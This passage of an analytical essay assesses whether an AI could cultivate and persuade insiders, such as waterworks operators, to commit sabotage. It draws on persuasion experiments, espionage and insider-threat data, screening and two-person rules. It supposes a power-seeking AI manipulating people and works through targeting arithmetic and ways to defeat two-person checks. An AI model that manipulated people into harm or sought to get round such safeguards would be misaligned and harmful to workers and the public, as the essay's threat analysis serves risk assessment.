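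Average accuracy also hides a problem with unusual people. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also worse at capturing differences between people on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tried to predict personality from people's writing, found that models often stay close to what is typical. It warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. Someone who would wreck a pump for an online friend is far from typical, so that person's twin would probably behave too normally.

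### From survey answers to a rare act

A survey question has a few possible answers, and many people choose each one, but almost everyone would refuse to commit sabotage. A model could predict that every employee in the country would refuse and be right more than 99.9% of the time, but it would be useless to a persuader because it wouldn't identify the few who might agree.

Even much more common life events are hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams received thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 US families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes.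 They did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family. Today's models might extract more from the same data, but such a small improvement from so many teams suggests that the data probably lacked much of the information needed.

Because sabotage is rare, even an excellent predictor would be unreliable. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would commit sabotage if a skilled persuader asked, and a predictor correctly flags 90% of these people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among a million people, 100 would comply, and the predictor flags 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 who would refuse. Only 90 of the 50,085 people flagged, or roughly 1 in 550, would comply.

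These rates are invented and probably overstate how accurate a predictor would be, since nobody has enough examples of persuaded saboteurs to train one. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to comply as a randomly chosen person, which would help an attacker with a very long list of names. But the argument about knowing one person well starts with a particular person who has access, such as the technician on the night shift. Learning that the technician isn't flagged doesn't change the technician's mind, and if the technician is flagged, the odds of refusal are still more than 500 to 1.

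### Rehearsing on a simulated person

A persuader might not need to predict whether someone will comply if it can find the approach that makes them comply. To find that approach, the AI would rehearse thousands of conversations with the simulated technician and use the one that worked best.

Simulated people seem too easily influenced for rehearsing on them to be reliable. Park and colleagues ran their simulations through five published psychology experiments, and even the richest ones exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. They got the order of the effects largely right, with a correlation of 0.92 between the simulated and real sizes, though five experiments are few. A rehearsal might therefore show which approach works better on people in general but badly overestimate how well it works.

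If an AI tries 10,000 approaches on an imperfect simulation of a person, the one that works best may exploit a flaw in the simulation rather than a weakness in the person. Trying more approaches makes this more likely. Attackers who use a substitute model to fool an image classifier face the same problem, but they can quickly test the result on the original classifier and try again. Someone who receives a strange request from a trusted friend may not give that friend another chance.

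The closest thing to rehearsal in a large experiment is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's political opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 percentage points to an effect of 7.3 for open-source chatbots, but only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 for the most advanced chatbots.

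So choosing replies by their predicted effect works, at least for opinions. But the method predicted only one turn ahead, and it was trained on data from thousands of people who had already had such conversations. No similar data exists on people who were talked into sabotage, so an AI planning months ahead would have to rely on simulations for the most important steps, where they are probably least accurate.

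### What months of contact could add

Repeated contact could make up for some of this, because the AI would learn from each response. In the earlier example, each flag multiplied the odds of compliance by 18. If the AI could run several different tests, each as accurate as the first, the odds would rise quickly. The table shows the chance that someone flagged by every test so far would comply. In the last column, anyone the first test wrongly flagged has a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged by each later test, instead of 5%.

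| Tests passed | If the tests' errors are unrelated | If the tests tend to repeat the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 556 | 1 in 556 |
| 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 310 |
| 3 | 37% | 1 in 172 |
| 4 | 91% | 1 in 96 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth. Someone who is lonely and likes to please may answer every message, keep every secret and do every small favour, yet still refuse to hurt anyone. Each test would count this person as promising. The tests would have to measure willingness to do harm, which is hard without asking the person to do some. Asking too early may lose the target or alert the employer, but a persuader that never asks learns only how much the person trusts it. The feedback link is therefore weakest in showing whether someone who trusts the persuader would commit sabotage.

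Contact also changes people. The technician who would refuse in January might agree in June, after a divorce or months of conversation, and a prediction made in January would miss the change. A persuader that can raise someone's willingness doesn't have to find a person who is already willing. This is the best reply to the base-rate argument, but it holds only if contact changes what the person will do, not just how close they feel to the persuader.

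The best evidence so far suggests that people feel closer to an AI over time whether or not it has much information about them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had each person's results from a detailed questionnaire, another's had access to the earlier conversations, and the third's had neither. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to think it more competent, at about the same rate.

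After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice, perhaps because they found it unsettling that a stranger seemed to know a lot about them. The difference had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. People revealed personal information more often as the days passed, and the increase was faster with the chatbot that remembered them. Memory could therefore help a persuader collect more data without having to ask for it.

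Five days is short compared with the months that romance fraudsters take. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations in which the same people returned over four weeks to discuss one topic, such as climate change. Researchers could use it to check whether a model's predictions about someone improve from week to week, as the chain requires. But the dataset covers opinions, which are the easiest thing to predict about a person.

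### How much tailoring adds

If knowing a person well helps with persuasion, a persuader should do better with facts about its listener than without them. Several experiments have tested this.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that people cite most often, including for the claim that GPT-4 beat humans in most one-on-one debates. In it, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts and one side was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when given the same facts.

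That result compares a tailored AI with an untailored human, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this finding came from a calculation error. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, so tailoring may have helped a lot or not at all.

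Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments had nearly 77,000 participants, enough to measure much smaller differences. They tested three ways of tailoring, giving the chatbot people's own explanations of their views and, in some cases, nine facts about their background and politics. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* had found no advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4, though Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that better models might do more with the same information. In politics, at least, the strongest argument may be much the same for everyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise traces AI's advantage over experts mainly to how much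 information it can supply quickly.

Tailoring has a larger effect when people have little reason to prefer one option. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive stocks, discuss them with an AI that favoured a particular ranking, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's values and circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, against 35.0% when it didn't. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both groups. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more often correct.

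This is the best recent evidence for the chain, because a few personal details shifted decisions by 24 percentage points. But the participants were choosing between options that were about equally good, with none of their own money at stake. A technician deciding whether to disable an alarm isn't indifferent. Tailoring roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. If it also doubled the odds of sabotage, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would become 2 in 10,000.

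Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments with similar results, in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change what they gave to charity. Tailoring can even reduce persuasion. Yazan and colleagues' most persuasive assistant was the plain one, which neither adopted a warm tone nor related its arguments to the person's work or hobbies. The tailoring may just have been clumsy, since the tailored assistant announced that it was explaining things in terms of the person's background, and a better persuader would presumably be more subtle.

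Wrong information about a person can also make an appeal less persuasive than no information would. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals and let them donate part of a ten-cent bonus. In the first of two experiments, appeals tailored to the reader raised no more than generic ones, and appeals tailored to a different sort of person raised less. In the second, each tailored appeal received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and each generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

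Most of these experiments used a handful of facts and a single conversation, so they are a weak test of an AI that has studied someone for a year. Such an AI might know of a secret grievance, which could be a much better guide to what would move the person than their age or politics. The defender of the chain can reasonably argue that nobody has yet tried this kind of tailoring. But if that argument is right, more information should help more. So far, people have felt no closer to a chatbot given their answers to a long questionnaire than to one given no information about them, and a two-hour interview didn't improve predictions of what people would do with real money.

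### What would confirm or break the chain

The decisive test would separate the effect of knowing the person from the effects of general skill and time spent together. An AI would talk to each participant for several weeks, then write a plan for persuading them to do something harmless that they had said they would refuse to do and that would require a real sacrifice. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant to receive the plan written for them, a plan written for someone else, or the best generic plan, with the same amount of contact in each group.

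If people's own plans succeeded far more often than both alternatives, and the advantage grew with each week of contact, the chain would have passed its hardest test so far. If they did no better than other people's plans, in a study large enough to detect a useful difference, then knowing someone well would not help a persuader get them to do that kind of act. All three plans might also succeed equally well after weeks of contact. Persuasion would then be dangerous for a different reason, because a persuader wouldn't need to know anyone especially well.

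## The case that reaching enough people matters more than skill

A persuader doesn't need to know anyone especially well if its plan can work even when almost everyone refuses. A system that talks to enough people should eventually reach the few who are ready to do serious harm.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues for a version of the claim that reach matters more than skill. The blogger thinks an AI that wanted power could choose a "portfolio of human proxies", and notes that AI companies can already reach almost a billion people through their chatbots. Some of those people respond to romance, and others to religious awe, adventure or feeling cleverer than everyone else. A persuader with a billion conversations can try all of these appeals and see who responds.

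The blogger then suggests that an AI might not need a crowd if it could win over the head of an AI company. That may be true, but it is a different argument, because persuading one particular person takes the skill that searching through many people was supposed to make unnecessary.

One commenter describes an AI that is likeable but not especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it and start acting on its behalf, perhaps without being asked. The commenter thinks that even five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted each other through a shared AI, would be "a force to be reckoned with". Another commenter suggests that an AI could find one charismatic person and let that person do the persuading.

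How much such helpers would add depends on how many more people each one recruits. If ten recruits bring in five, and those five bring in two or three, the total levels off at about 20. If every ten bring in more than ten, the group keeps growing, as a successful cult does.

The commenter who imagined the team of five also gives a reason to doubt that scenario. Engineers and security experts would be the most useful recruits, but the people this commenter has seen declare their love for a chatbot were mostly older, and about four-fifths were women. This is only one person's impression, but the people who are easiest to win over may not have access to anything important.

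### The arithmetic of a large search

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose an AI contacts 1,000,000 people and 1% of them (10,000) engage with it. If 10% of those (1,000) come to trust it, and 0.1% of those who trust it commit sabotage when asked, the AI finds one saboteur on average. It might find none, or two or three, and the chance that it finds at least one is about 63%.

Suppose the AI needs someone at a particular waterworks with 40 operators. At the same rates, the chance that at least one of them commits sabotage is about 4 in 100,000. If all 40 somehow engaged with the AI and came to trust it, the chance would rise to about 4 in 100.

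| Who could do it | Engage | Of those, trust | Of those, act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 1,000,000 people | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Any of 40 operators | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| Any of 40 operators | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Any of 40 operators | 1% | 10% | 100% | 4% |
| Any of 40 operators | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 50% |
| One particular operator | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
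| One particular operator | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If anyone could carry out the sabotage, an AI can make up for less skill by contacting more people. An AI that doubled all three rates would find eight saboteurs on average instead of one, and an AI of ordinary skill would find as many by contacting eight million people. The waterworks has no more operators to contact, and doubling all three rates there raises the chance of finding a saboteur only to about 3 in 10,000.

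For an even chance of sabotage at the waterworks, the product of the three rates would have to rise about 17,000 times. If every operator engaged with the AI and trusted it, the product would rise 1,000 times, and the share of trusting operators who act would still have to rise 17 times, from 0.1% to 1.7%. If only that last share rose, even to 100%, the chance of sabotage would be 4%, because so few operators would trust the AI.

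If the waterworks gave all its operators the same good assistant, the AI might not need much persuasion to get them to engage with it and trust it. Its chance of success would then depend on what share of the people who trust an AI would commit sabotage for it. That share would have to be 500 times higher for the AI to have an even chance of persuading one particular operator. In the stock-ranking experiment, tailoring only roughly doubled the odds of a much easier change.

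The 0.1% could also mean two different things. Perhaps every trusting person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing each time the AI asks. An AI that asked all 40 operators once a month would then have an even chance of getting at least one to agree within about a year and a half, if nobody reported it. Or perhaps 1 person in 1,000 is willing and the other 999 would always refuse. Asking again would then gain nothing, and there is a 96% chance that the waterworks employs nobody who would agree. The AI would have to make someone willing, which a large search was meant to avoid.

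### Whether anyone will do

The third view is strongest when the attacker doesn't care who acts or where. Someone who wants a fire in any public building can use almost anybody, which may partly explain how Russian fraudsters have turned some of their victims into arsonists. But to disable the cooling system at one particular plant, an attacker needs one of a few trained people whose employer has vetted them.

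Many attackers would fall in between, because any of many similar sites would satisfy them. Suppose there are 1,000 waterworks with 40 operators each. At the original rates, the chance of finding at least one saboteur among the 40,000 operators is about 4%. But if all 40,000 engaged with the same AI and trusted it, it would find 40 saboteurs on average. Each waterworks would then have about a 4% chance of having a saboteur. Its manager could reasonably consider that risk tolerable, while a regulator responsible for all 1,000 would expect dozens of attacks.

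Foreign intelligence services already search for people with access in roughly this way. CPO Magazine's *Chinese Espionage Uses LinkedIn Recruitment to Target Security and Intelligence Officers* describes a joint warning from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand about recruiters who pose as consultants and offer jobs to people who handle secrets. Cuts at the Pentagon have made such people easier to approach. According to ClearanceJobs' *Cleared and Looking for a Job* (2026), tens of thousands of people skilled in intelligence, defence and cyber operations are looking for work and answering recruiters' messages.

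Such approaches sometimes succeed. ASIS International's *The Cost of a Connection* (2019) describes how a Chinese recruiter contacted an American named Mallory on social media. Mallory eventually took eight classified documents to Shanghai, and US customs officers found $16,000 in his bags when he returned. But he passed on information rather than damaging anything, and he did it in person.

Searching within a small group also makes it more likely that somebody will report the attempt. Massey (2023), a security director at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, described a foreign recruitment campaign against its staff. Over 15 days, 57 employees received the same email, and only three reported it. Even at that rate, someone who approached all 40 operators at the waterworks would have about an 88% chance of being reported at least once.

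Reporting can be much more common than that. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which psychologists had a fake recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary send three increasingly obvious LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of another company. Up to 39% reported them. Skilled cultivation would probably be reported less often, because a friend who has been chatting about football for six months is harder to recognise as a threat than a recruiter. Reports would also be less useful if the persuader was searching among a million people, because each one would go to a different employer or police force.

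### Who betrays an employer

Researchers know much more about insiders who spy than about insiders who commit sabotage. The two crimes differ, but outsiders try to get trusted insiders to commit both. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 66 who began in 1990 or later and whose route into espionage was known, 39 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends recruited eight, and family members recruited three.

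The volunteers' cases support the idea that some insiders are ready to act and only need somewhere to go. They most often contacted a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the likely ones. If such people could talk to an AI at home, some of them might approach it without it having to search for them. But a lack of persuasion can't have been what held these people back, since they approached the foreign government themselves.

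The 11 people recruited by friends or relatives are better evidence for the commenters' idea that an AI could work through human helpers. A brother already has the contact and trust that a stranger would need months to build. The AI would still have to find a brother willing to draw his family into a serious crime.

Intelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a former KGB major. Herbig found that money was the most common motive among those who began spying in 1990 or later, but it applied to only 28% of them, compared with 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came next at 22%, followed by grievances and the wish to please someone, which were almost equally common. About two-thirds of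 these offenders received no payment, partly because the authorities intercepted many before they could hand anything over.

The wish to please someone is the motive closest to what a remote friend would try to create, and it leads some people to commit serious crimes. Deception isn't on the MICE list, and conviction records rarely capture it, because courts generally convict people of espionage only if they knew what they were doing. Herbig's figures wouldn't include an engineer who switched off the cooling for what she thought was a test.

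Grievances seem to matter more in sabotage. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 92% of cases, the insider had first suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, a dismissal or a dispute with the employer. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders, most of whose cases went through US federal criminal courts. Only 51 showed signs of being disgruntled, but 34 of those had committed computer sabotage. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of the whole group.

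The 92% figure has no comparison group, so it can't be used to identify saboteurs. Setbacks at work are extremely common, and almost no one who has one commits sabotage. Bunn and Sagan say that nobody knows how much disgruntlement increases the chance that an insider will sabotage a nuclear facility.

A persuader that looked for people with grievances would therefore improve its odds by some unknown amount. Some of the people it found might have acted anyway, and it would only give them a target or a time, but that could still make an attack much worse. In 1982, Rodney Wilkinson, an insider working with the anti-apartheid African National Congress, detonated explosives he had placed on a reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, which had not yet started operating. Most insider sabotage has been less dramatic. Bunn and Sagan mention a US count of 32 possibly deliberate acts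 of damage at nuclear reactors and their construction sites between 1974 and 1980. Investigators attributed most of them to insiders.

Spying is also open to more people than sabotage. Among the offenders since 1990, 44% had no current security clearance, and some relied on memory, accomplices or documents they had kept. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, lost his access to a satellite control network and retired with technical data that could have helped someone disrupt it. He sold the data to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000. Insiders can take documents home before losing access, but an attacker who wants physical damage usually needs someone who currently works at the site. This rules out most of the job-seekers who answer fake recruiters.

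None of these figures gives the rate needed for the arithmetic, which is the share of people approached who are recruited. The databases contain people who got caught, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many others were approached and refused. Insiders are much easier to turn if a service approached 100 people for each recruit than if it approached 100,000.

### What screening changes

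Employers at sensitive sites check the backgrounds of the people they hire and watch for signs of trouble later. In the example, this lowers the share of trusting operators who would commit sabotage. If screening kept out four of every five willing people, the chance of sabotage at a waterworks where everyone trusted the AI would fall from about 4% to 0.8%. Nobody has measured the reduction for sabotage, so it could be larger or smaller.

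One reason to expect a modest reduction is that few personal traits distinguish future offenders. Researchers have found that narcissistic and antisocial personalities are common among spies, but *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* notes that relatively few people with these traits commit malicious acts.

People also change after the background check. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years and had his colleagues' trust when he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. Continued monitoring is supposed to catch such changes, but it depends on colleagues speaking up. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access outside the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it.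 Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

Attackers can also use screening to decide whom to approach. Of the 57 MITRE employees in the campaign that Massey described, 50 had a Secret or Top Secret clearance. This matters most when an attacker can choose among many sites. Screening that cut the rate to a fifth would help one waterworks a lot, but across 1,000 waterworks where every operator trusted the same AI, it would still leave an expected eight saboteurs, down from 40.

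### When two people have to act together

A two-person rule has a much larger effect, at least in theory. Suppose the 40 operators work in 20 fixed pairs, everyone trusts the AI, and any dangerous operation requires both members of a pair. If each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that a given pair will both agree is 1 in 1,000,000. The chance that at least one pair on the site will do so is about 2 in 100,000, roughly 2,000 times lower than the chance of finding one willing operator without the rule. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* says that such rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version.

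But multiplying the two chances works only if one person's decision doesn't affect the other's. Otherwise, the chance that both take part is the chance that one agrees multiplied by the chance that the second goes along once the first has agreed. The second person may go along without meaning any harm, for example because they believe a willing operator who says that head office has ordered a test. Suppose this works half the time. Any of the 40 operators could be the willing one, so the chance for the site is 40 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 2 in 100. That is half the risk without the rule and 1,000 times the risk calculated by treating the two decisions as independent.

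A persuader could also reach both people separately. If both operators ask the same AI assistant whether a procedure is safe, their two signatures rest on a single opinion. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once.

Physical coercion can defeat the rule too. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers went to the managers' homes dressed as policemen and took their families hostage, and the managers then helped them. A remote contact can't take hostages, but the case shows that two honest people can both give in when they are under the same pressure.

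Insiders also conspire without anyone deceiving or threatening them. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, assassinated her in 1984, months after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes were insider conspiracies, and the Software Engineering Institute found that 11.5% of the malicious insiders it studied had colluded with another insider. These figures show that insiders often find partners, yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The 10% and 11.5% figures don't measure how often a two-person rule fails, since most of the workplaces probably had no such rule.

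Adding people doesn't necessarily make a site safer. Sagan has argued that each additional guard is another person who might cooperate with an attacker, and that guards may shirk because they expect others to do the checking. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons for thinking that extra guards can backfire, including common-mode failure. Bunn replies that a larger staff also makes it possible to require two people for every critical task. Whether an extra operator adds risk therefore depends on the site's rule. If any one operator can disable the cooling alone, hiring another raises the risk, but if it takes two people who check independently, the extra operator may give the site enough staff to follow that rule.

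The rule therefore protects best when the second person can independently check whether an instruction is genuine, for example by calling a supervisor on a known number. It adds very little protection when the second person signs because a colleague already has.

### The number nobody has

The most important missing figure is how many screened staff who trust a remote contact would do something seriously harmful for that contact. The closest study, *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024), measures a much earlier step. The researchers recruited 72 MITRE employees, three-quarters of them with security clearances, for a study of security training. They then told the employees the study was over and spent a year sending them messages from invented strangers who wanted sensitive information.

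On average, participants replied to 2.6% of these messages and reported 43%. Having a clearance made no substantial difference to either rate. Staff who had practised spotting such messages reported 55% of them, while those who had only read training slides reported 31%. Replies were unevenly spread, and at least one person answered five of the 12 messages. A persuader that noticed this would concentrate on that person, who might be unusually trusting or just polite.

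The 2.6% is higher than the 1% engagement rate in the invented example, so clearances may do little to stop strangers from starting a conversation. But these employees had volunteered for security training, and answering a message is far from wrecking a pump. The study didn't measure how many would have come to trust the sender, or what they would have done next.

Better data on approaches by foreign intelligence services would help, if it included the people who refused. The services presumably know how many people they approach for each one they recruit, but they have no reason to publish it. Employers with a two-person rule could also record how often the second person stops an improper request, which would show how independent the two people's decisions are.

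At a site where one person can act alone, a contact whom all 40 operators trusted would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a saboteur if 1 in 100 trusting, screened operators would commit sabotage. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 4 in 10,000. A study the size of the MITRE one couldn't distinguish between these two rates. Ruling out a rate of even 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 refusals and no agreements.

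## Whether effects measured in experiments carry over to costly acts

No ethics board would let researchers try to persuade operators to damage equipment. Experiments on AI persuasion instead ask people to change an opinion, sign a petition or give up part of a small bonus, so any conclusion about sabotage is an extrapolation. Some people argue that if an AI can beat professional fundraisers at getting donations, a better one might persuade people to do far more than donate. Others think there is little to worry about, because the effects are small and have hardly appeared outside the laboratory.

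### AI against expert persuaders

Until recently, experiments suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Only one of the 12 comparisons measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended.

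AI has since beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of the June 2026 paper that reported this result, covers four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

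The researchers gave the humans good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats.

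| Human persuaders | Average rise in agreement, in points | How much further the AI moved people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average, after allowing for chance.

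AI therefore seems to be superhuman at persuasion in short text conversations about policy, though salespeople or negotiators might have done better than debaters. Every persuader was also a stranger to the participant, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a close friend or relative.

### Why the AI won

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

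The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people were persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues had found the same link in their earlier political experiments, for which they checked 466,769 claims. Accuracy seemed to matter less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

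The tie somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the AI was no better than a well-trained human once it had to write at the same pace. It also suggests that the AI's lead depends on the time limit. A human debater can't type 37 claims in 14 minutes, but a human fraudster with three months can send thousands. The lead may therefore shrink when a target is cultivated over months, although an AI could still talk to far more people at once than any human.

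Extra facts may also persuade insiders less than they persuaded participants. Most participants had probably given little thought to the policy they discussed, whereas an operator knows the plant better than the AI does. The danger is greater if the claims are false, because participants were bad at noticing false claims. But the hypothetical technician who feared his plant was poisoning the town could have tested the water, which is easier than checking 37 statistics during a chat.

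### Changing minds and getting people to act

Facts appear to matter much less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to get each participant to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

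Those are large effects for a short conversation. The first experiment also included requests that took more money or effort, and the effects on these were smaller. Participants gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. When they could raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, they made 2.3 more clicks on average, but that difference could be due to chance if one petition about child poverty is left out.

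Each experiment tested several versions of the AI, with different models or instructions. The versions that changed attitudes most did not tend to collect the most signatures, as would be expected if the AI changed people's behaviour by changing their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. In the second experiment, a version told to give people information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best version, which could mix all the strategies.

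With so few versions, the correlations are very uncertain. The first experiment's result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, and the eight strategies in the second differed so little in signatures that any correlation would be hard to detect. The analysis also compares versions of the AI rather than individual people, so it doesn't rule out that people whose minds changed were more likely to sign. It does show that a persuader's success in changing opinions poorly predicts its success in getting people to act.

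In a further analysis, which is more relevant to insiders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas behaviour changed mainly among people who already did. They compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. They describe the analysis as exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

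An unwilling insider is like a participant who doesn't support the petition. If the pattern holds for more serious acts, an AI might convince such a person that the plant's managers are corrupt without making them much readier to damage the plant. An operator who already has a serious grievance is more like someone who already supported the petition, and a conversation might be enough to get them to act. This favours the view that an AI would have to search for willing people over the view that it could make almost anyone willing.

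The comparison still makes persuading someone to commit sabotage look easier than it would be. Someone who supports animal welfare and signs a petition for it is doing a small, harmless thing they approve of. An operator can hate the boss and still be horrified by the thought of cutting off a town's water, so a persuader would have to do more than get the operator to agree with a grievance.

### Donations to charity

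The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether AI's lead over experts extends to behaviour. After a conversation lasting a median of 10 minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experts were canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

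So AI can beat professionals at getting people to act, at least when the act requires little of them. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, which differs from arguing about an issue. They did not repeat this experiment with an AI limited to human speed, so its lead may again have come mostly from volume.

Much of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from the size of donations. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give anything, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average. The difference in how many people gave is more relevant to sabotage, because an operator either disables the alarm or leaves it on. As in the charity tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discounted, participants were not asked to do anything that was really against anyone's interests.

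### How long the effects last

An insider who agrees to sabotage may have to stay willing for days before they can act. In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone from the four experiments again, and 2,782 participants from the first three re-rated the policies they had discussed, most of them five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is consistent with no remaining effect.

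Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more of it than the comparison group.

Some effects last longer than others. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026, written for Forethought) mentions an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. But these experiments have found nothing close to a single conversation permanently changing someone's values.

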